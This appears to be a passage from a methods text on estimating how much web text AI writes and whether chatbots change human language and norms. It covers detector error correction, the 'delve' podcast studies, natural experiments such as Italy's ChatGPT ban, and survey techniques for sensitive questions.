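In the last section, the researcher corrected an LLM's labels with a sample that people had coded. That doesn't work here, because people can't reliably tell by reading who wrote a page. But she can estimate the detector's error rates from texts whose origin she knows. The false positive rate is the share of human pages that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI pages that it catches. Together they produce the observed share:

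observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. With 10 percent of pages flagged, a false positive rate of 1 percent and an assumed detection rate of 90 percent, the true share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 10.1 percent, because the false positives and the missed AI pages almost cancel out. If the false positive rate were 3 percent, the true share would be 8.0 percent. Visokay and colleagues found that the same detector caught only 72 percent of the AI texts in one English benchmark, though not necessarily at the same threshold. At that detection rate, with 1 percent false positives, the true share would be 12.7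 percent.

A detector's error rates have to be measured on the same kind of text that the study examines. Visokay and colleagues set their detector to flag 1 percent of human texts in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only web pages from before 2022. It flagged 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language, apparently because of text from website templates.

False positives distort estimates most where AI text is rare. In 2026, Pew Research Center's detector flagged 1.03 percent of .edu pages and 0.76 percent of .gov pages. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written pages, the corrected share is 0.03 percent for .edu and slightly below zero for .gov, so nearly all of these flags could be errors. But the 1 percent rate comes mainly from .com pages. In 2021 and 2022, the detector flagged only about 0.5 percent of .edu pages and 0.3 percent of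 .gov pages. If those are the false positive rates, roughly half of the 2026 flags would be errors. The 2026 .gov figure is based on only five flagged pages out of 669, and the earlier rate would have produced about two.

Pew's low figures don't show that universities and governments hardly use AI. After correcting for errors in both directions, Visokay and colleagues put the shares at 6.1 percent for .edu and 5.8 percent for .gov. Their estimates for December 2021 are 1 to 2 percent, which is probably leftover error. The increases since then, 4.9 and 4.0 points, are therefore more reliable, and they are still several times Pew's figures.

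As with the LLM's labels, a false positive rate from 2021 may be out of date by 2026, for instance if people have started to write like chatbots. Visokay and colleagues let their error rates change once, after 2021, and estimated that 23.6 percent of all pages contained AI text in August 2026, with an interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent. In a smaller trial, they let the false positive rate drift from one crawl to the next. The estimate then fell to between 9 and 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed, and they couldn't tell from the data which version was right. The published interval is therefore much too narrow for anyone who doubts that the error rates changed only once.

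### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it counts | Date | Share with AI text | Corrected for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All sampled English pages | July 2026 | 10% | no |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | no |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | mid-2025 | 35% | no |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with enough text | August 2026 | 23.6% | yes |
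| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | 32.8% | yes |

The two figures of 35 percent measure different things, so the match between them may be partly a coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues took pages that the Internet Archive had first saved in a given month, up to May 2025. They scored only the longest paragraph of each page, and left out pages where it had fewer than 100 words. Pew's dated pages were still online in July 2026 and had appeared at any time in the previous three and a half years. If AI's share of new pages has been growing, a group that reaches back to 2022 should have a lower share than the newest pages alone.

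The gap between 10 and 32.8 percent is more surprising, because both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and footers, left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, added a second detector and corrected for AI text that the detectors missed. They estimate that without these restrictions, Open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 percent of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10 percent, but 10 is below it, so some of the difference remains unexplained, though a different threshold could account for it.

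None of these studies would help our researcher much with her forum. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, and a comment like "rents went up after the last cap, so I'm voting no" has eleven. The mixture method suits her better because it pools thousands of short comments. She would need comments from 2021 as examples of human writing, and chatbot-written comments on the same topics.

### Text that AI edited

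Most of these counts include text that a person wrote and AI revised, but there is no agreed point at which AI editing becomes significant. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tests detectors on edited passages, concludes that the threshold depends on how much AI editing one is willing to accept. The choice of detector can also determine whether such text is counted, without anyone noticing. Visokay and colleagues report that Open Pangram flagged 94 percent of a set of texts that people had written with AI, while Binoculars, a detector based on predictability, flagged 34 percent.

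AI editing and AI generation change style in different ways. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compares human writing with AI-generated texts and with 273,420 AI-edited texts. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human writing and used words more evenly. Editing increased variety only slightly and made word use less even. Simple measures of style therefore distinguished edited texts fairly well from generated ones, but much less well from human writing. A mixture method trained only on generated text could miss much of the editing.

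A single score for a whole text also hides what kind of editing took place. Small changes throughout can add up to the same score as a few rewritten sentences, so *MixDetect* (2026) estimates the amount of AI editing word by word. To study reason-giving, the researcher would want to know whether a chatbot corrected someone's grammar or supplied the argument. Even a perfect detector couldn't always reveal this, because a person can ask a chatbot for three reasons to oppose a rent cap and then type them out in her own words. The researcher would have to ask the commenters, who may not want to admit that a chatbot gave them their reasons.

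## Detecting a change in language and attributing it to AI

To show that AI has changed how people write or speak, researchers have to establish that the language changed and then rule out other causes. They usually compare collections of text or speech from different years, which can differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Comparing one year with another

A forum's comments from 2021 and 2026 come partly from different people, so the forum's language can change on average even if nobody changes how they write. A researcher can limit the comparison to people who posted in both years, but people who stay on a forum for five years may be unusual.

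Even a carefully balanced collection of speech can change in makeup between periods. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. But the later episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast were much longer, so its share of all the words rose from 21 to 31 percent. If its guests talk more formally than those on most of the other shows, formal words would become more common in the collection even if nobody spoke differently.

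A change in transcription software can also look like a change in speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, noticed that "um" became unusually frequent in YouTube's transcripts from around May 2020. They suspect that YouTube had switched to software that writes down fillers, so they transcribed all their recordings with a single program instead.

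Words also gain new uses. A count of "swift" includes Taylor Swift, a programming language and a banking network, and "prompt" became more common after 2022 as people started talking about prompting chatbots. For words that ChatGPT uses disproportionately often, Yakura and colleagues used an LLM to filter out occurrences with the wrong meaning.

A newer problem is that collections meant to record human writing now include AI text. Anderson and colleagues point out that linguists used to assume a person had written the texts they studied. If "delve" appears in an essay from 2026, the writer may have adopted the word or pasted in a chatbot's paragraph. Researchers studying what readers encounter should keep AI text in the collection, but those studying how people express themselves without help need a source that excludes it.

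Researchers can still recover many baselines. Old comments, articles and recordings survive in large numbers, and researchers can count things in them that nobody counted at the time. Podcasts are especially useful because the same software can be run on audio from 2017 and 2026. Everyday conversations are mostly lost. The expectations that make giving reasons a norm are also lost, unless researchers happened to survey people about them.

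A researcher needs several years of data from before LLMs, because the language may already have been changing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained programs to guess scientists' native languages from their papers in English. The programs' scores fell by 10 to 12 percentage points between the earliest papers and those written after LLMs arrived, which suggests that scientists' writing had become more alike. But most of the fall came before ChatGPT, around the time neural machine translation spread in 2016, and the later fall was not statistically significant. Someone who compared only the earliest and latest papers could easily have attributed the whole fall to chatbots.

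### Writing styles before and after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) uses more than 880,000 texts to test whether writing has become more uniform since ChatGPT. Its observational analysis and rewriting experiment support different conclusions.

The observational part covers about 778,000 texts from 2018 onwards: short stories from a Reddit forum, local news articles from the website Patch, and abstracts of computer science preprints. Sourati and colleagues scored each text on five features of complexity, such as the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they then calculated the variance of these scores, which is low when texts are similarly complex. They fitted this model to the results:

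variance = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × (1 after ChatGPT's launch, 0 before) + b₃ × time since launch

Here b₁ is the trend before ChatGPT, b₂ is a sudden jump at its launch, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The estimate of b₃ was negative for all three sources, so the variance either began to fall or fell faster. Among the preprints, the variance was already falling, and it then fell almost three times as fast.

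A significant sudden drop appeared only in the local news, although the paper's discussion describes an immediate shock without limiting it to local news. Even that drop is hard to attribute to AI, because few local reporters could have changed their writing within weeks of the launch. Patch itself may have changed something.

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI text in past months helped to predict the variance, beyond what the variance's own history predicted. It did for the preprints and the stories, but not for the news. This test, known as Granger causality, can't establish that AI text caused the change in variance, because something else could drive both series. The test on the Reddit stories is particularly fragile because it uses the previous 20 months of each series. That means fitting 41 coefficients to 62 months of data, and a model that flexible can easily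 fit accidental patterns.

The analysis also has no comparison group, so it assumes that the old trends would otherwise have continued. It provides good evidence that styles became more uniform after 2022, and moderate evidence that AI contributed.

In the experiment, Sourati and colleagues had three LLMs rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The main results cover twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. The variance fell in eleven of them. Ten of these reductions were significant, and the paper reports them as 21 to 50 percent. In the twelfth combination, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23 percent. The rewriting clearly caused these changes, since it is the only difference between the two versions of each text.

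But real writers don't all have their texts rewritten, and a partial change can behave quite differently. Suppose a share p of texts goes through an LLM. The variance of the whole collection is then

(1 − p) × V₀ + p × V₁ + p(1 − p) × d²

where V₀ is the variance of the untouched texts, V₁ that of the rewritten ones, and d the difference between their average complexity. If V₀ is 1, V₁ is 0.7 and people rewrite 30 percent of texts, the variance falls by 9 percent as long as the averages are equal. If rewriting also raises complexity by two-thirds of a standard deviation, the last term adds 9 percent and the fall disappears. This is a realistic worry, because average complexity did rise after ChatGPT in all three sources. A flat trend in variance therefore wouldn't show that AI has left writing alone.

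Neither part of the study shows that people's opinions have become more alike. In the experiment, the rewritten texts kept nearly all of their original meaning, according to a comparison of embeddings and a small check in which four of the researchers rated 20 pairs. So two commenters could still take opposite sides on a rent cap while writing in the same polished style. But the LLMs received finished texts and neutral instructions such as "rephrase". People who ask a chatbot what to think about rent caps may well end up with the same arguments, but the experiment didn't test that.

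Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) merges the study's two parts when it reports, based on more than 880,000 texts, that LLMs are making writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. The finding about meaning comes from roughly 10,000 texts that LLMs rewrote for the study. For the other texts, nobody knows what the authors would have written without AI.

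### One word in unscripted speech

Yakura and colleagues avoided the problem of pasted text by studying speech. The July 2026 version of their paper uses podcasts, because people in an unscripted conversation choose most of their words as they speak. If they say "delve" more often, the word has probably entered their own vocabulary.

They started with 1.4 million episodes. To exclude monologues, they required at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute slice. A classifier then removed conversations that sounded scripted. They trained it on 399 episodes in which human coders had listened for hesitations, repetitions and other slips that are rare when people read aloud. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. The classifier is about 90 percent accurate, so some scripted talk probably remains.

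Yakura and colleagues looked for words that ChatGPT favours by having OpenAI's models polish human texts and comparing how many texts contained each word before and after. "Delve" ranked highest. The odds that a preprint abstract contained it were about 380 times as high after editing by GPT-3.5 as in the originals.

The next step was to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. No comparable English-speaking population lacked access to it, so Yakura and colleagues built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected series, out of other words. They did this in four steps:

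- They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because a speaker who says "delve" may be replacing one of them.
- They kept only words that ChatGPT neither strongly favours nor avoids.
- Of these, they chose the 100 whose frequency had moved most like that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT.
- They gave these words weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, so that the weighted average followed "delve" as closely as possible before the launch.

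Most of the 100 words got a weight of practically zero. The largest weights went to "arc" (0.24), "dose" (0.20), "convey" (0.16), "trauma" (0.12) and "Mars" (0.11). For the period after the launch, the same weighted average is the estimate of how frequent "delve" would have been without it.

The method predicts the frequency of "delve" from words with a similar history, such as "Mars". A similar meaning isn't needed and would be a drawback. But events that affect these words and not "delve" can distort the prediction. People presumably said "dose", another of these words, more during the vaccination campaigns and less afterwards, which could pull the prediction down and make "delve" look unusually frequent.

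Placebo tests partly address this worry. Yakura and colleagues treated each of the 100 comparison words in turn as if it were the affected one, and built a synthetic control for it. They then divided each word's prediction error after the launch by its error before the launch. "Delve" had the highest ratio of all 101 words. A word picked at random would rank first with probability 1/101, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. With other ways of choosing and weighting the words, the p-value ranged from 0.01 to 0.09. The 0.09 came from a test with only ten comparison words, where the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09.

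A second placebo test replaced ChatGPT's launch date with 28 false dates, all early enough that the following 18 months ended before the real launch. As a group, the words that ChatGPT favours most showed, on average, almost no acceleration in use after the false dates and a clear acceleration after the real one. If ChatGPT had merely picked up words that were already becoming fashionable, one would expect some acceleration earlier.

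The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its synthetic control, with 95 percent intervals.

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after launch | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
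| Mixed sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The rise is clear in science and technology podcasts, but the later drop below the synthetic control is less certain because its interval includes zero. In the sample that mixes all kinds of podcast, the rise was small and could be due to chance, although Yakura and colleagues write of an influence at "population scale".

A 44 percent rise in "delve" is also small in absolute terms, because the word is so rare. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, it went from 2.9 to 4.3 occurrences per million words. At 150 words a minute, that is one extra "delve" in about 80 hours of talk. No listener would notice this, and detecting it took a huge collection of recordings.

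The rise of "delve" could still be a fluke, so Yakura and colleagues examined the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most out of 3,535. Relative to their synthetic controls, 28 of these words became more common after ChatGPT's launch and eight became less common. The change was clear for 13 of the 28 and two of the eight. The average acceleration was more than twice what random sets of 36 words would plausibly show, and it was almost as large without "delve". It amounts to about 7 percent a year, or 11 percent after 18 months. The paper's higher figure of about 50 percent is for the typical word at its peak.

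When the researchers searched for the words whose use had changed most, whether or not ChatGPT favours them, they found "pandemic" and "vaccine" falling and "python" rising. This is why researchers have to choose the words to track from what ChatGPT writes. If they had started from the words that changed, they could have wrongly attributed many large shifts to AI.

The method relies on the untestable assumption that ChatGPT hasn't affected the comparison words, which Yakura and colleagues admit they can't guarantee. If chatbots are changing all of our vocabulary a little, the method would only pick up the difference between their effect on the words they favour and their effect on the words they treat neutrally.

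### From a chatbot's words to a person's

The podcasts can't show how individual speakers picked up the words. To test one possible route, direct conversation with a chatbot, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. For each object, action or property, the chatbot was randomly assigned one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", and always used it. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

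Because of the random assignment, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the experiment lasted only one session, and the effect may wear off within hours. People also adopt the words of human conversation partners, to a similar extent according to Yakura and colleagues. A chatbot differs mainly in that it talks to millions of people at once.

Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied 22.1 million words of podcasts and reached a more cautious conclusion. Of 34 words that other research had linked to AI, 20 occurred in their data. These 20 became about 23 percent more common after 2022, in an average that gave more weight to the more reliable changes, compared with 3 percent for a set of synonyms. They left open whether AI caused the increase or the language was changing anyway. That was reasonable, because they had only one total for each period and couldn't see whether the words were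 already becoming more common before 2022.

The studies found the same general direction of change and a rise in "delve", though the 47 percent increase in Anderson and colleagues' data was not statistically significant. However, "crucial" and "groundbreaking" rose in Yakura and colleagues' analysis but fell by 25 and 41 percent in Anderson and colleagues' smaller collection. The studies cover different periods and podcasts, but the conflicting results are still a good reason to trust the average over many words more than any single word.

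### When a marker stops working

By the time GPT-5 came out in 2025, "delve" was no longer a sign of AI editing. Preprint abstracts edited by GPT-5 were less likely to contain the word than the human originals. Speakers may also have started to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI, as writers of scientific abstracts apparently did. A researcher who began in 2026 and averaged over all the years since ChatGPT came out could miss the change, because the rise and fall in the word's use could cancel out.

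The fall in the use of "delve" may itself be an effect of AI. If someone says "explore" because "delve" now sounds like a chatbot, AI has changed their speech by making them use the marker word less. A marker's frequency therefore can't reliably track AI's influence over time. It is safer to follow a large set of words for each model, chosen from its output, and to decide in advance which period each set covers.

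Yakura and colleagues were also lucky with their timing. For about 18 months, most chatbot users talked to the same model, GPT-3.5, which had a precise launch date and used certain words unusually often. Today people use models from several companies, which replace them every few months. One model may often use a word that another rarely uses, and there is no single date at which to expect a change. Words that chatbots haven't affected are probably also harder to find after four years of chatbot use.

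### Bans, delayed launches and invitations

Instead of relying on one launch date, a researcher can look for people who lost access to AI, or who got it later than others. She compares how much each group changed, which economists call difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the group whose access changed) − (change in the comparison group)

This removes permanent differences between the groups and anything that affects both equally. It assumes the groups would have changed by the same amount if access had stayed the same. She can check whether they moved in parallel beforehand, but can't prove that they would have continued to.

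*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses a delayed launch on Change.org, a website where people write and sign petitions. In October 2023 the site gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in Australia got it eleven weeks later.

Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words (49 percent) longer. Petitions also became 23 percent more similar, as measured by embeddings, which reflect both style and subject. But petitions did not receive comments more often. The share with a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3.

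The main threat to this result is that something else happened in Australia during those eleven weeks. The referendum on 14 October, for example, may have changed what Australians petitioned about. However, the petitions had moved in parallel before the launch, and Corpus and colleagues got consistent results with a synthetic control that also used petitions from New Zealand and India. They found the same pattern among people who wrote petitions both with and without access, so the change doesn't come from new kinds of users.

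These figures measure the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI wrote just over half of the petitions by people who had access, so the effect on the AI-written petitions is probably larger than the average. Some writers in every country also already used ChatGPT on their own, so the study measures what a built-in tool adds when chatbots are already available.

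Bans let researchers look for changes when people lose access to AI. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, over 8,000 in all. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered.

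The 50 percent figure is very imprecise. The drop was 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4, and its standard error implies an interval from roughly 9 to 91 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four kinds of activity in two groups of users, and this was the only significant result of the eight.

A later study of the same ban, by the same team but with 36,000 users, reached a different result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, while less experienced ones produced more. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian programmers with those in France or Portugal. Because differences between the countries' users could bias the estimate, it matched users on their profiles and their activity before the ban.

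A ban also rarely removes AI completely. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose soon after the block, and so did use of the anonymity software Tor. GitHub's AI assistant kept working throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the programmers may have lost time looking for ways around the ban, in which case the study's result would reflect the disruption more than the effect of working without AI. The problem is worse for norms and habits of speech, because four weeks without a chatbot are unlikely to undo what people have learned from it.

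When no ban or delay is available, the researcher can create a difference herself through randomised encouragement. She can't force people to use a chatbot, or to give it up, but she can invite a random half of them to try one. Suppose that 60 percent of the invited group then use it, against 40 percent of the others, and that 32 percent of the invited group's comments give reasons, against 30 percent. She divides the difference in the outcome by the difference in use:

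(32 − 30) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 10 percentage points

This is the effect on people who use a chatbot only because of the invitation, not on those who would have used one anyway or who refuse even when invited. The invitation must also affect the comments only through chatbot use. If it praised chatbots for "helping you make your case", it might prompt people to give reasons even if they never opened one. And the invitation must not lead anyone to use a chatbot less.

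The invitation changes the behaviour of only one person in five, so the difference between the groups is a fifth of the effect she wants to measure. Detecting it takes about 25 times as many participants as it would if the invitation changed everyone's behaviour.

Offering people access may not be enough to change what they know or believe. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe an experiment by Chen and Yang, who gave random Chinese internet users a way around censorship. Free access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information. Their knowledge and political beliefs changed only when the researchers also encouraged them to use the access.

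### Effects that pass between people

Randomising individuals doesn't solve the problem that AI also affects non-users. People learn from each other how to argue, which words to use and whom to trust.

Suppose commenters on a forum give reasons 30 percent of the time. A researcher gives a random half of them a chatbot, which directly raises their rate by two points. But everyone on the forum starts to suspect that machines write the longer comments and puts less effort into their own, which lowers the rate by four points in both groups. Users end up at 28 percent and non-users at 26. Comparing the two groups shows a gain of two points, although the rate for the whole forum has dropped from 30 to 27 percent.

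The randomisation worked, so the comparison correctly measures what a chatbot does for one person when half of the others have one. But it can't show what happens when a community adopts chatbots, because the non-users live in the same changed community.

The petition study may contain a real example. Independent raters found that petitions from writers with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive, but the petitions attracted no more comments or signatures. This may be because petitions compete for readers' limited time. If one writer has a better draft, she may win signatures that would have gone to someone else, but if half of all writers have one, the advantage largely disappears. An experiment that gave the tool to a few randomly chosen writers might have shown an increase in signatures. Corpus and colleagues compared whole countries, so their result includes the effects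 of competition.

Speech habits can also spread to people who don't use AI. Yakura and colleagues simulated 2,000 speakers who copy words from their neighbours, and added a single source that always uses the same word and reaches up to 10 percent of them. The word also became more common among speakers with no direct contact with the source. The simulation shows only that such spread is possible. If "delve" spread this way, the podcasts would include both speakers who got it from a chatbot and speakers who got it from a colleague, whereas the picture-guessing experiment covers only words picked up directly from the chatbot.

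To measure these indirect effects, a researcher can randomise whole forums, schools or towns. In the invented example, she would give the chatbot to half the members of some forums and to nobody in others. Non-users in the forums with the chatbot would give reasons 26 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for members of the forums without it, an indirect loss of four points. If she also varies the share of members who get the chatbot, she can see whether the loss grows with adoption.

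Randomising whole forums requires many of them. If a researcher randomises 20 forums with 1,000 members each, her precision depends much more on the number of forums than on the number of people, because members of one forum tend to change together. The forums also have to be fairly separate. If people move between them, the suspicion of machine-written comments will reach the comparison forums, and the measured effect will be too small.

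## Measuring views and behaviour that people hide

Forum comments, podcasts and petitions record what people are willing to say in public, which on some subjects differs from what they think or do. A commenter who privately considers a rent cap foolish may defend it because everyone else on the forum supports it, or she may falsely deny that a chatbot wrote her last post. A confidential survey removes some of the pressure to hide such things, but people still hide them when answering surveys.

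### Why public opinion can jump

Preference falsification means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term in a 1987 article, *Chameleon Voters and Public Choice*, and developed the idea in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He distinguishes it from self-censorship, which is staying silent. People who censor themselves are missing from an archive of comments, while those who falsify their preferences appear in it with views they don't hold.

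In Kuran's theory, people weigh the discomfort of pretending against the social penalty for speaking up. The penalty is smaller when others have already spoken up, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before she will.

Suppose ten members of a forum privately oppose a rent cap but say they support it. The first will speak out against it even if nobody else has. The second will do so once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first person's comment is enough for the second, their two comments are enough for the third, and soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose the second person has started work at a tenants' charity, so she waits for two others instead of one. The first person speaks and nobody follows, because the second and third are both waiting for two. Only one of the ten now opposes the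 cap publicly, although all ten hold the same private views as before.

Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including dissidents and intelligence agencies. People's private views can change a great deal without anyone noticing for years, and even a tiny change in circumstances can greatly alter what they say in public.

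If our researcher found such a jump in the forum's archive after chatbots arrived, chatbots might have persuaded people, or AI-written posts might have changed which side appeared to be in the majority. Return to the case where only one person speaks, and add one AI-written comment against the cap that readers take for a person's. There now seem to be two opponents, so the second and third members speak. That brings the apparent total to four, which is enough for the fourth and fifth to speak, and eventually all ten do. This can happen even if the AI-written comment persuades nobody. Many AI-written comments in favour of the cap could instead keep opponents quiet, if people respond to the share of opponents rather than their number.

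Preference falsification also affects the reasons people give. Kuran points out that to pretend convincingly, people have to repeat arguments they don't believe and keep quiet about the ones they do. The researcher's count of comments that give a reason would include these insincere arguments. Newcomers who read nothing else may come to believe them sincerely.

### Misjudging what others think

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people make the same mistake about what others think. Preference falsification can cause it. If all ten forum members pretend to support the cap, each may think she is the only one who opposes it. But either can occur without the other. Under a hated government, people may know that their neighbours are pretending too. People can also misjudge what others think when nobody is lying, as in Bicchieri and Chavez's experiment, where proposers overestimated how many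 others would consider a coin flip fair.

To tell falsification from pluralistic ignorance, a researcher needs to know what people say in public, what they guess about others, and what they say when they trust that nobody can trace the answer, which is the hardest of the three to measure. Suppose 10 percent of members oppose the cap in their comments, the average guess is that 15 percent oppose it, and 60 percent oppose it in a survey they trust. The difference between 10 and 60 suggests falsification, and the difference between 15 and 60 is pluralistic ignorance. Researchers also use guesses of this kind to measure the expectations that make up a norm.

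### When people hide things from a survey

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) proposes a more precise test of whether a topic is sensitive than whether it seems embarrassing, which is what researchers often go by. Under this test, people misreport only if they have someone in mind whose opinion matters to them, believe this person could find out or infer their answer, think they know which answer the person prefers, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. This person can be the interviewer, a spouse within earshot, the authorities, or the respondent herself, if she doesn't want to admit something to herself.

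The same question can be sensitive for one group and harmless for another. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), an interview study of 19 computing students, most described hiding their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Eight of them were comfortable mentioning it to close friends or where others were using AI openly. At a company that wants its staff to use AI, an employee who avoids it may claim to use it more than she does. A survey that covered both groups could produce an accurate average even though many answers were false, because underreporting in one group could offset overreporting in the other.

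People may also admit to an action but hide its effect on them. Blair and colleagues re-examined a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. Respondents reported receiving money from a party or politician about as often when asked directly as when the method concealed their individual answers. But they were much less likely to say that the money had influenced their vote when asked directly than when their answers were concealed. Similarly, commenters might readily say that they use chatbots, but not that a chatbot changed their mind.

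### Asking without learning the answer

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides people into two groups. She shows one group a short list of harmless statements and asks each person how many are true for them, but not which ones. The other group gets the same list with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

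Suppose members of our researcher's forum frown on AI-written comments, and she wants to know how many privately accept them. When she asks directly, 20 percent agree that "there is nothing wrong with posting a comment that a chatbot wrote". In the list experiment, the group with four statements reports an average of 1.90 and the group with five an average of 2.25. The difference is 0.35, so an estimated 35 percent agree, and 15 points of agreement were hidden from the direct question. (These numbers are invented.)

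This calculation depends on two assumptions, which Blair and colleagues set out in the supplement to their paper. Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people answer the other four, and people must count it truthfully. The second assumption is doubtful for anyone who agrees with all five statements, because answering "five" reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one. Someone who agrees with none of them also reveals her view by answering "zero". Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that rarely all apply to the same person.

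The method is also imprecise, because most of the variation in people's answers comes from the harmless statements. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of one statement, the standard error is the square root of 1/1,000 + 1/1,000, or 4.5 percentage points. The margin of error is about 9 points, so if the estimate is 35 percent, actual agreement could be from 26 to 44 percent. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of less than 2 points.

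Randomized response hides each answer behind a coin toss. The researcher asks people to toss a coin in private and say "yes" if it lands on heads or if the sensitive statement is true for them. Since half should get heads, the overall share of yes answers is

share of "yes" = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

If 67.5 percent of people say yes, the true share is (0.675 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 35 percent. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" refers to the coin or the statement. With 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. The method only works if people toss the coin and follow the instructions.

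An endorsement experiment measures views on a sensitive cause without asking about it. Everyone rates something else, such as a politician, but the researcher first tells a random half that the politician supports the cause. If that information lowers the ratings, some people presumably oppose the cause. This method gives respondents the most protection, but the researcher needs a statistical model to estimate the share of people who oppose the cause from the drop in ratings. She must also assume that the ratings changed because of people's views on the cause. If most people already knew the politician's position, the ratings might not change even if opposition were widespread.

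### A test with a known answer

Researchers can rarely check these methods, since they use them where they don't know the truth. A referendum is an exception, because the votes are secret but the total is public. In 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment to its constitution declaring that life begins at conception. In a poll taken the day before, 44 percent of likely voters said they would oppose it, but 57.6 percent of voters did so in the referendum.

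For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro telephoned 2,655 people in 19 counties whom official records listed as having voted in a referendum. In those counties, 65.3 percent had voted "no", but only 30 percent of the people reached said they had voted "no", while 45 percent said they had voted "yes". Most of the others refused to answer or said they didn't know. Most respondents also answered one or two indirect questions.

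| Method | Gave no answer | Average error in the "no" share, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 19% | −24 |
| List experiment | 2% | −15 |
| Endorsement experiment | under 1% | +7 |
| Randomized response | 13% | +4 |

Randomized response did best. Of those who answered, 68.5 percent said yes, which implies that 37 percent had voted for the amendment and 63 percent against it, close to the true figure. For the endorsement experiment, Rosenfeld and colleagues asked people to rate the governor after telling half of them that he had campaigned for the amendment. In that half, 27 percent had an unfavourable opinion of him, compared with 24 percent of the rest. The model's estimate from this small difference was fairly accurate, but in samples of equal size its standard error was about twice that of randomized response.

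The list experiment was hardly more accurate than the direct question. People counted an average of 2.11 items on the longer list and 1.54 on the shorter one, which implies that about 56 percent voted "yes" and 44 percent "no". On the direct question, 40 percent of those who answered "yes" or "no" said "no". The list experiment's 95 percent confidence interval for the "no" vote, 31 to 57 percent, excludes the true result. (The smaller error in the table comes from a statistical model with extra assumptions.) The list answers also failed a standard check, because they implied that a negative share of voters belonged to one of the possible groups. Adding the sensitive item had probably changed how some people answered the rest of the list.

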